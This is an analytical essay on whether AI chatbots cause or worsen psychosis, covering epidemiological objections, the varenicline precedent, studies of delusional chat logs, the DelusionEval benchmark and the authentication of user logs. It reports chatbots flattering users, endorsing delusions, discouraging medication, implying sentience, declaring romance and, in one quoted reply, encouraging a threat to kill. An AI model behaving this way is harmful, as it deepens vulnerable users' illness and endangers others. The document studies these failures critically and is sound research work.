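But the calculation doesn't show that chatbots are safe. If they raised every user's risk of a first episode by 10%, they would cause about 32,000 additional cases a year. That would be a serious harm, yet the total number of cases would still fall within the pooled rate's range of uncertainty.

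Coincidence also can't explain what some of the logs contain. It can explain why Shah and Morrin's patient became manic in a week when he was using ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT encouraged his grandiose beliefs and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. A sceptic could attribute those replies to sycophancy. If hundreds of thousands of users become psychotic each year, many will type their delusions into a chatbot, and a chatbot that tends to agree with people will agree with some of them. Logs like his would then exist whether or not the replies made anyone worse. This is a good answer to the claim that the chatbot caused the illness, but a sceptic who gives it concedes that the chatbot gave bad replies to people who were already ill.

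### When the illness comes first

Becoming ill may cause people to use chatbots more heavily. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really the cause. Karthik Sarma's patient who takes many showers when becoming manic shows the same pattern.

In most cases of psychosis, according to Tong and colleagues, anxiety, depression and irritability appear two to four weeks before delusions or hallucinations. They also cite research in which loneliness and negative emotions predicted that people would start talking to a chatbot. Someone in those early weeks might sleep badly, avoid friends and start talking to ChatGPT at night. When delusions appeared later, the family would remember that the chatbot use came before them, although the illness had already begun.

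The order of events is a poor guide to the cause, because early symptoms can be vague and hard to date. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient had chatbot messages going back three months before she reached hospital, but the abstract does not establish when her symptoms started, so they may have come before the messages. A complete log with dates could help, since a doctor could look for the first odd idea and see whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. It would be less useful for symptoms that the user never mentioned to the chatbot.

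Reverse causation explains some cases less well. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who began using ChatGPT to help with his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he developed paranoia, insomnia and loss of appetite. Seeking homework help is unlikely to be an early symptom of psychosis, but most people start using chatbots with an ordinary task, including those who later fall ill for unrelated reasons. The homework therefore doesn't rule out an illness that began during those three weeks.

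Olisaeloka and colleagues call it "equally plausible" that people with an existing vulnerability are drawn to intensive chatbot use. They add that this use may then worsen the condition, a possibility sceptics tend to overlook. Similarly, drinking can worsen depression in a man who drinks because he is depressed. Reverse causation is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a chatbot made a healthy person ill, but a much weaker one to the claim that it made a sick person worse.

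### Old delusions and new machines

People with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for at least two centuries. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, trace the history back to James Tilly Matthews. In 1810 John Haslam described Matthews's belief that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines". Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of outside control after radio and television arrived. A 1997 case report described a patient with delusions about the internet.

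The largest recent study of the subject is Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*. They read the records of 228 adults who attended a day programme for psychosis at the University of California, Los Angeles, between December 2016 and May 2024. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 (51.7%) mentioned new technology. Forty thought that someone had hacked their computer, phone or WiFi, 21 believed in hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and 11 thought they were living in something like *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose life is secretly a television programme. (A table in the same article lists only 77 patients with technology delusions, so the exact share is uncertain.)

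The odds that a patient had such a delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 31%, so the rise may have been very small. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so an increase in delusions about AI since then could be part of an older trend.

The theme of a delusion is also weak evidence of what the patient has used. Bokhari and colleagues cite reports of patients who had delusions about the internet despite having no experience of computers or the internet. Similarly, a man who thinks an AI has chosen him as its prophet may have picked up the idea from the news. Burns and colleagues regard technology delusions as variations on old themes such as persecution and grandeur. On this view, chatbots may change the content of delusions without causing more of them.

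The comparison with older technology is limited because a chatbot responds to whatever thoughts a user types and can supply new details that the user had not considered. Matthews's air loom was imaginary, a radio broadcasts the same programme to every listener, and one patient in the UCLA study had the delusion that Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time". Even less responsive technology may affect what patients do. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat*, a psychiatrist describes patients who went so deep into online conspiracy theories that they did things they would not otherwise have done. That is a clinician's impression, open to the same objections as the chatbot stories. The long history of technology delusions is good evidence against counting every delusion about AI as a harm from AI, but it is much less helpful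 for judging a long conversation in which the chatbot took part.

### Publicity and what people notice

Publicity can increase the number of reports without any increase in harm. Once newspapers have described "AI psychosis", relatives look through phones, doctors ask about chatbots, and patients have a ready explanation for what happened to them. A psychiatrist who saw a patient with the same symptoms in early 2023 might have recorded delusions of grandeur and never asked about ChatGPT.

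Burns and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have become more aware of technology delusions over the years and asked about them more often, which could account for some of the 15% annual rise in their data. The study relied on notes from ordinary treatment, with no standard set of questions to ensure that staff asked about these delusions equally often each year.

Journalists also choose which stories to tell. Few would write about a woman who told a chatbot she was a prophet and saw a doctor on its advice. The chatbots in published stories, including the press cases that Tong and colleagues analysed, probably behaved worse than chatbots usually do with users who are becoming ill. Similar biases affect databases of submitted reports.

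Publicity makes the number of reports a bad measure of the number of harms. Any particular report can still be true, and publicity sometimes helps to uncover a real harm, as it did when a father told Lenz that he suspected thalidomide.

### The varenicline warning

Varenicline, sold as Chantix in the United States, is probably the best precedent for the sceptics, because it also involved psychiatric case reports and was later studied in a large trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 2006 based on trials with 4,690 people. Those trials showed no signal of suicide or serious psychiatric effects, according to a study of how the FDA's later warnings affected prescribing (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019).

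Davies and Thomas describe how accounts then emerged of patients who had become suicidal on varenicline, in anecdotes in the press and online, published case reports, and reports to the FDA's database. One of the case reports, *Visual hallucinations associated with varenicline*, also cites a patient whose acute psychosis continued after treatment stopped. The FDA issued its first alert in November 2007. In 2008, after a series of articles in the *Washington Times*, a congressional committee held a hearing whose title referred to varenicline as a "Suicide-Inducing Drug". On 1 July 2009 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and required the manufacturers to run a trial.

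Confounding was a serious problem from the start. Davies and Thomas point out that smokers are on average poorer and sicker than other people and more likely to have mental health problems. Trying to quit can itself bring on depression and agitation. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* (Zoorob, Levine and Hennekens, 2021) cites an analysis of the reports in the FDA's database, which found that nearly half of the people in them had a psychiatric history and 42% were taking psychiatric drugs.

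Better evidence came slowly. In October 2011 the FDA announced the results of two studies that compared people on varenicline with similar people on nicotine replacement. Neither found more psychiatric hospital admissions in the varenicline group, but the estimates were imprecise, and the FDA kept the warning. In the larger study, with 14,311 varenicline patients, the results were compatible with anything from a 60% lower risk to a 46% higher one.

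The trial it had ordered, EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015 at 140 centres in 16 countries. The trial randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016, *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*). About half had a psychiatric disorder. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting what. The main outcome was the share of people with a moderate or severe psychiatric side effect.

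| Participants | Varenicline | Placebo | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | 1.28 points lower (2.40 lower to 0.15 lower) |
| Psychiatric disorder | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) | 1.59 points higher (0.42 lower to 3.59 higher) |

Anthenelli and colleagues concluded that the trial showed no significant increase in psychiatric side effects from varenicline or bupropion. The FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning on 16 December 2016, nearly seven and a half years after ordering it.

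In the varenicline trial, 50 of the 1,015 people with a psychiatric disorder who took a placebo had a moderate or severe psychiatric adverse event within months. If they had been taking varenicline outside a trial, any of these cases could have been written up as a convincing report of harm from the drug. This makes the placebo group the most useful part of the trial for interpreting stories about chatbots.

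The trial did not, however, prove the case reports wrong. Among people with psychiatric disorders, the results are consistent with up to 3.6 additional cases per 100 people treated. Anthenelli and colleagues also enrolled only stable patients and excluded people at high risk of suicide or with recent drug or alcohol problems, who seem the most likely to appear in an alarming case report. When the FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning, it described the risk as lower than it had suspected but "still present", especially in people with a history of mental illness. Varenicline shows that a large number of psychiatric reports can make a risk look much greater than it is, but it remains unclear whether the real risk was zero.

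### What false alarms and delays cost

The varenicline warnings may have led to deaths by discouraging use of a drug that helps people stop smoking. In EAGLES, the odds of quitting were 3.6 times as high on varenicline as on placebo. Desai and colleagues found that in the health system for American military veterans, the number of patients on varenicline fell by 68.7% within a year of the FDA's 2008 advisory, from 32,581 a quarter to 10,182. They estimated that about 20,500 veterans who would otherwise have quit kept smoking, and that 454 of them may have died as a result. They acknowledge that this depends on several assumptions, and they could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from the effect of the veterans' health system's own warnings. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell less, by 38%.

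A better-known example involves the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Some parents had linked the developmental disorders to the vaccine. Davies and Thomas cite the fall in vaccination that followed as a warning about false signals from case reports. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, partly because it falsely claimed that doctors had referred the children consecutively, in the ordinary way. The paper is therefore an imperfect precedent for honest case reports, but it shows why readers should ask how a set of cases was assembled.

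Defenders of early action reply that people can also be harmed while waiting for a trial. Thousands of children were born with thalidomide injuries while doctors looked for the cause, and nobody could have justified a trial in pregnant women to confirm it. Despite their criticism, Desai and colleagues also think early drug warnings probably help some patients. Without the varenicline case reports, the FDA would have had no reason to order the trial that corrected them.

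The more harm a response could do, the more evidence it should require. Smokers who gave up varenicline lost an effective treatment for a deadly habit, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles. Asking a newly psychotic patient about chatbot use takes a minute, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose if a chatbot stopped advising people in a manic state to refuse their medication. A few case reports are not enough to justify the much bigger step of telling everyone with a mental illness to avoid chatbots.

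Chatbot companies also replace their products faster than researchers can run a trial like EAGLES, which took more than three years to complete and another year to publish. If someone had started such a trial on GPT-4o when Ms. A was using it, OpenAI would have moved her to GPT-5 long before the results came out.

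## The case for reading logs as a record of what the chatbot did

The transcript from Shah and Morrin's patient shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking olanzapine. Finding out whether ChatGPT worsened his mania would take something like a trial. People who hold the third view therefore treat a log as direct evidence of how the product behaved, but as weak evidence about what happened to the user.

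### Conduct and outcome

Researchers use a control group to estimate what would have happened without the product. A claim about what the chatbot did does not require that estimate, just as nobody needs a control group to show that a pharmacist handed over the wrong pills.

The sceptics' estimate of roughly 300,000 coincidental first episodes a year among ChatGPT users is also a weaker objection when logs are read as a record of what the chatbot did. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT made any particular user ill, but with so many ill users, there is also good reason to check how it replies to them.

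A claim about a chatbot's conduct needs a genuine and reasonably complete log, which is a separate problem. It also needs a standard for what the chatbot should have written. The standard is obvious when a user threatens to kill someone, but less so when a user describes a delusion. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, even though it looks like the right reply. Ending the conversation may be unsafe. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, though they accept that this proves nothing about any particular chatbot rule. Two reviewers could therefore agree that a chatbot endorsed a delusion and still disagree about what it should have written instead.

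A chatbot can also cause harm without behaving badly. Morrin and colleagues describe users who deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, without any overtly unsafe reply from the chatbot. They add that people in very different mental states can write similar things, so nobody can reliably judge a user's state from a transcript. A log with nothing objectionable in it therefore does not prove that the chatbot did no harm.

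### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* as the first in-depth study of logs from such cases. Jared Moore, a researcher at Stanford University, had earlier tested chatbots with scripted prompts. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, he became convinced that simulations weren't enough and that he needed real users' conversations.

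The team collected logs through an online survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and from the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The survey asked people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their logs. The team advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Journalists referred some of the participants after investigating their stories, and their reporting corroborated the events described in those logs.

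The final sample had 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. Where the team could identify the model, 81.0% of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5. One user became convinced of having discovered a new branch of mathematics, and another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The team had few official diagnoses or health records, and only four users gave their age and sex.

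Five of the researchers read samples from the logs and listed behaviours worth counting. They started with 53 behaviours and ended with 28, which they call codes. Some codes apply to the user's messages, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot's, such as implying that it is sentient. A psychiatrist on the team helped refine the list.

Moore and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label nearly 400,000 messages for 28 codes because there were too many to label by hand. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched the code's description. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes. To reduce false alarms, the team set the threshold at 9 for codes about violence and self-harm and for a few others.

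### How far to trust the labels

To check the model, the team labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Half were messages the model had flagged, and half were chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer, and the majority view decided the label.

Moore and colleagues report agreement as kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.613 among the researchers and 0.566 between the model and the researchers' majority answer. The model matched the majority answer for 77.9% of the messages.

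Nearly all of the model's errors were false positives. It missed eight of the 191 messages that the human majority counted as matches, but flagged 116 that the majority rejected. Among the random messages, it flagged 49, while the human majority flagged 25. If the same ratio held for the full set of logs, the true rates would average about half the model's.

The errors differ greatly by code, as the table shows. The second column is the average of each user's rate, so the heaviest users don't dominate it. The last two columns come from the check and are rough because it covered only 20 messages per code.

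| Code | Average share of messages | Flagged by the model in the check | Confirmed by the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 18 | 15 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 13 | 4 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 14 | 5 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 12 | 9 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 14 | 13 |
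| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbot encourages or enables violence | 0.1% | 10 | 3 |

We can therefore be fairly confident that chatbots often implied they were sentient, but not that they gave users grand significance in more than a third of their messages. The paper's example of low agreement is the code for misrepresented abilities. The model's agreement with the human majority on this code is only 0.08 in the text but 0.25 in an appendix table. Both figures are poor, and the researchers did not agree with one another very well on this code either.

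For the two most sensitive codes about users, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been 62% too high. Because they read only flagged messages, they could not find ones the model had missed, such as a suicidal remark phrased as a euphemism. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for people to read.

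### What the chatbots wrote

The preprint gives conflicting figures for three of the main results. It puts sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. It gives both 17% and 33.3% for how often chatbots encouraged violence, and both 19 and 15 for the number of users who expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues' summary of the published paper uses more than 70%, 33.3% and 15 of 19, and these are the figures to quote.

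Signs of delusion appeared in more than 45% of all messages, counting both the users' and the chatbot's. Every user treated the chatbot as a person in some way and expressed friendship or a similar bond. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

Chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, they acknowledged the user's distress in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

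The 33.3% figure, which has attracted attention, is among the least reliable in the study. The researchers checked the users' violent messages by hand but did not correct the model's labels on the chatbots' replies. In a separate check, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the model had flagged as encouraging violence. All three researchers agreed on 19 of the 20 messages in that check, so the errors were not because the code was hard to judge. If only three in ten of the labels behind the 33.3% were right, the true figure would be nearer 10%. It is probably higher, because a flagged reply is more likely to be a real case when it follows a real threat. The label for discouraging violence did just as badly in the check, so chatbots may also have discouraged violence less than 16.7% of the time.

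Reading a reply directly avoids this problem. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, "do it with her beside you". That reply is unacceptable whatever the man did next, and no labelling error could change that. A few dozen replies that people have read in context are better evidence of a chatbot's conduct than a percentage calculated from hundreds of thousands of automatic labels.

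### A sample chosen for delusions

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, along with those in other languages or in formats they could not process. The presence of delusions among the remaining users is therefore a result of this selection, not a finding, and the selection also raises the share of delusional messages. This was a reasonable choice for describing what happens in such conversations, which was their purpose, but the study can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users become delusional or how often chatbots encourage delusions.

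The study also has no comparison group. Researchers don't need one to show that a chatbot encouraged one man's threats, but to show that sycophancy is typical of delusional conversations in particular, they would have to know how common it is in other conversations. GPT-4o may have praised people just as lavishly when they asked about recipes or cover letters. Moore and colleagues accept that several of their codes describe behaviour that also occurs in ordinary chats, and they advise against using the list to separate delusional logs from others.

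Nearly half of the messages (48%) came from two users. The user with the most messages supplied 121,415, while the five with the fewest supplied 3,406 in total, each from a single conversation. Averaging the rates by user reduces this imbalance, but it gives a person with 125 messages the same weight as one with 121,415. The crisis figures are based on even fewer people, as only three users had five or more messages about suicide or self-harm and only two had five or more with violent thoughts.

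People who join a support group or answer a survey about chatbot harm are likely to have had unusually bad experiences. This matters much less when logs are used to show what a chatbot did than when they are used to estimate how often it happens. If a log shows that a chatbot encouraged a threat of murder, the company has something to fix, however the log reached the researchers.

### Romantic messages and long conversations

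In the study, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The study's method can't establish that chatbots keep people talking by flirting with them.

For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

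The number b measures how much longer the conversation continues after a message with the code than after one without it at the same relative position. But at any given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends entirely on the conversation's total length. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. So the equation mostly tests whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations.

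Suppose a user and a chatbot exchange 900 messages about physics before the user writes something romantic, and the conversation ends 100 messages later. A 20-message chat about a recipe has only two messages left when it is also 90% of the way through. The equation would link the romantic message to a much longer remaining conversation, although romance had nothing to do with the first 900 messages.

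Differences between users could produce the same result. A lonely person may both write more romantic messages and talk for longer, whatever the chatbot replies. The researchers' margins of error account for many messages coming from the same person, but this does not remove such differences. Heavy users seem to account for much of the romantic messaging. The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, about 21.5% of the total, but the average share per user was 9.1%.

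According to the paper's abstract, which is suitably careful, romantic messages could "promote or result from" heavy use. According to its less careful conclusion, relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". To test that claim, researchers would need to vary how warmly a chatbot responds while keeping everything else the same. The log alone can still support a narrower criticism. If a company's policy is that its general-purpose chatbot should not declare love for users, each declaration breaks the policy, even if it doesn't make anyone stay longer.

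### Who influenced whom

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 users' logs to look for the chatbot's effect on the user. From the labels for delusional messages, they built a statistical model in which each such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. A version in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user.

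In their estimates, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and exceeded the users' effect after about two turns. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This is the easiest of the three results to accept, because it concerns only the chatbot's output and fits how a language model works from the earlier text of a chat.

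The result about users requires more caution. Mehta and colleagues state that a pattern over time is necessary but not sufficient for causation, and that something unobserved could drive both sides. For example, a user whose mania is building may write more and more delusional messages while a sycophantic chatbot matches them. The labels could also create some of the pattern. The labelling model was given the three previous messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional. In their online summary, Mehta and colleagues cautiously call the evidence "consistent with feedback loops".

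### Replaying the logs to other models

A log shows how one model behaved with one person, and the company has often replaced that model since. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned chat logs into a test that can be run on any model.

Researchers cut 18 users' transcripts into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they used automatic filters to find windows where the behaviour was common and that made sense without the rest of the conversation. For behaviours related to violence or self-harm, the user also had to have expressed such thoughts earlier. Eight researchers then reviewed the candidates by hand, removed identifying details, and kept up to 50 windows per behaviour. This left 589 different conversation histories, some of which are used for more than one behaviour.

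The test evaluates one reply at a time. The model under test receives the real conversation up to a user's message and writes the next reply. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, judges whether that reply shows the behaviour in question. The test then discards the reply and continues with the original transcript, including what the original chatbot wrote.

The team tested 16 models, some at more than one setting. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge flagged for each of five behaviours. A higher figure is better in the last column.

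| Model | Endorses delusion | Implies sentience | Romantic interest | Enables violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
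| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 did best on most of these measures and Grok 4.20 did worst. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o scored worse on delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed less romantic interest than the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies. A company could pick a measure on which its product looks good, so reading the results for each behaviour is better than reading an overall ranking.

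Comparing a model's test results with the original transcripts makes the model look much safer than it is. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of its replies when tested again, compared with 85.4% in the transcripts. This is probably mainly because the researchers picked excerpts where the original replies were bad. A chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, so a second attempt will usually be milder. It is fairer to compare models that all took the test. Across the four delusion-related behaviours, the rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

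Longer histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies in the standard test, and in 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages before the test window. Tests that use a single question may therefore miss failures that occur in long conversations, and some of the 19 users had conversations of more than 1,000 messages.

A more basic limit of the test is that each model continues a conversation that another model began. GPT-5.4 may receive a history in which the assistant has repeatedly told the user it loves them, and it has to reply as though it had written those messages. If GPT-5.4 had handled the conversation from the start, it might have declined, and the conversation would never have reached that point. The test could therefore make a model look worse than it is. It also can't show whether a good reply would have helped, because the user's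 next message comes from the transcript whatever the model replies.

Other features could make models look better than they are in daily use. The test leaves out memory of past chats and the company's own system prompt. Moore and colleagues think it may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in some real products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit with simulated users, found large differences between ChatGPT's replies in its ordinary interface and its replies through the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use. The replacement names the researchers inserted to protect users sometimes look out of place, which might also help a model detect that it is being tested.

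Using an automatic judge raises the labelling problem again. In earlier checks on these behaviours, GPT-5.1's agreement with people was 0.509, slightly below Gemini's 0.562. Moore and colleagues also list a threshold of 5 out of 10 for the codes about violence and self-harm, where the earlier study used 9, so a weaker match now counts. Some results also depend on very few people. The windows for encouraging violence came from four users, and those for romantic interest from six. However, the main comparisons between models kept the same direction whichever user the team left out.

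Other researchers can check some of this. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) lets them apply for the anonymised conversations if they promise not to try to identify anyone. The release has 725 windows and 18 behaviours, slightly more than the paper reports, so anyone repeating the analysis would first need to work out which windows the team used.

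## Whether a log supplied by a user is authentic and complete

A log is good evidence of what a chatbot did only if the chatbot wrote the replies in it and nothing important is missing. A user could forge a reply, but a genuine reply can mislead too if the user has cut the message that asked for it. The best-known court dispute over a chat log, between Adam Raine's family and OpenAI, is about missing context rather than forgery.

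### Six forms of log, from strongest to weakest

| Form | What it can show | How it can mislead | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records obtained in a lawsuit | What the company's servers stored | The company may have deleted some chats, or may hand over only a sample | Compare them with the user's own export |
| Full account export | Every chat still in the account, with dates | The user can edit the files, or delete chats before exporting | Compare it with shared links or the company's copy |
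| Shared link | Text on the company's own website | It may show a single reply or stop early, and the user can update or delete it | Check the web address, save a copy, ask for the export |
| Copied text | The user's version of what both sides wrote | Anyone can change or remove any word | Ask for a shared link or an export |
| Screenshots | How the chat looked on the screen | The user can crop them, or change the page before taking them | Ask the user to open the chat while someone watches |
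| Reconstruction from memory | What the user understood and remembers | The user may get the wording, order and omissions wrong | Look for surviving fragments and messages to friends |

It is debatable whether screenshots or copied text are better evidence. Screenshots take slightly more work to fake, but copied text usually covers more of the conversation, and researchers can search it.

Company records are the best check on a user's log because the user has had no chance to change them. They may also contain details users never see, such as the exact model version, the system prompt and any safety alerts. But a company defending a lawsuit has a stake in the outcome, and it can produce only what it has kept. Anderson Kill, an American law firm, describes a case in which a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a one per cent sample of its chat logs, excluding temporary and deleted chats. Such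 a sample could show how ChatGPT usually behaves, but it would probably contain little or nothing from any particular user.

A full export is the best record most people can get for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export is a ZIP file containing the conversations in JSON (a structured text format), other account data and a viewer that opens in a browser. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, so a doctor can't count on getting one during an appointment. People with ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts can't export their own chats and have to ask the workspace's owner, usually their employer. Someone who became delusional while using a work account may not want to ask.

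According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, people on individual plans can export their chat history from the website or the desktop app, but not from the phone apps. Anthropic warns that exports from business accounts leave out anything already deleted by a user or by the organisation's retention settings.

Once an export is on the user's computer, anyone with a text editor can change a reply in it. OpenAI's export instructions don't mention a digital signature that would expose the change. An investigator can record a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one character of the file changes its hash. However, this reveals only changes made after the investigator received the file.

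Shared links can help an investigator check whether a user has altered a log. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a personal export lists the user's shared links, with an ID for each link and its conversation. The investigator could ask the user to create links to a few important chats, then open them on chatgpt.com and compare the text with the export. If they match, the user is unlikely to have altered those chats. The check is free and does not require OpenAI's help, but it can't reveal chats the user has deleted.

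A shared link can be misleading on its own because it may contain a single reply without the rest of the conversation. A link from a personal account also leaves out messages added later unless the user updates it, so a reader may miss a subsequent correction or dangerous answer. The link stops working if the user deletes the chat or the account.

Forging a screenshot takes very little skill, because web browsers let people change the text of a page on their own screen. A screenshot of the altered page looks just like a real one. Watching the user open the conversation in the app and scroll up from the disputed reply is a much better test than studying the image for signs of editing.

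None of these checks rules out a staged conversation. A user can ask a chatbot to play a sinister character, or to repeat a sentence word for word, and then share only the result. The reply would still match the company's own records, because the chatbot did write it. To catch this, an investigator has to read what came before the reply, including the user's standing instructions and other chats.

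### What even a full export may leave out

Logs often omit the model version. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for nine of their 19 users. Dates help narrow it down, but a company can change a model without changing its name.

Besides the company's system prompt, a log may lack the user's own instructions, which the user may not think to mention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that people who open a shared link can't see the user's custom instructions, but an export includes them. If a link shows ChatGPT addressing a man as a prophet, the export might reveal that he had told it to do so in every chat. Users can edit or delete their instructions at any time, so an export made in August may not contain the instructions ChatGPT received in May. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a project (a folder of related chats and files) can also have its own instructions,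 which override the user's general ones.

ChatGPT's memory is even harder to recover. ChatGPT keeps revising the information it draws from past chats, so what it used for a reply may have changed by the time anyone investigates. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so a lawyer who wants them would have to act quickly.

An export does not include deleted chats, so it may lack the chat in which an idea first appeared. Users may delete chats out of shame, for privacy, or on advice, as Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient did, so deletion is not a sign of dishonesty. Temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the normal history, can leave a similar gap.

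The conversation shown on screen can hide edited prompts and discarded replies. Chatbots commonly let a user rewrite an earlier message or ask for another answer, and the conversation then continues from the new version. If a user asks whether his theory is right and regenerates the reply nine times until the chatbot agrees, the result can look the same as if it had agreed the first time. An investigator should ask for the original data file as well as the readable version, because the data file may contain the abandoned attempts.

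A voice session is normally saved as a transcript, which loses tone of voice and may contain transcription errors. An export from one company also omits conversations with other companies' chatbots. If a user took an idea from Gemini to ChatGPT, the idea would look like the user's own in the ChatGPT log.

Gaps in a log matter more for some claims than for others. If a chatbot encouraged a user to attack someone, a missing custom instruction might explain the reply but would hardly excuse it. A claim that the chatbot was the first to suggest a delusion is much easier to overturn, since a single missing chat could show that the user raised it first.

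### Why a rerun settles little

A chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, so entering the same prompt again is a poor test of a disputed log. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a prompt 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 reruns will all produce safe replies. A matching reply also proves little about what the chatbot said in the original conversation, as the doctors in the bromide case acknowledged about their own query to ChatGPT.

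Someone who tests a log by rerunning it may also be using a different product without realising it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports on 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models. GPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat interface as through the API. Rerunning a GPT-4o log through the API would therefore probably make the model look worse than it did to a ChatGPT user.

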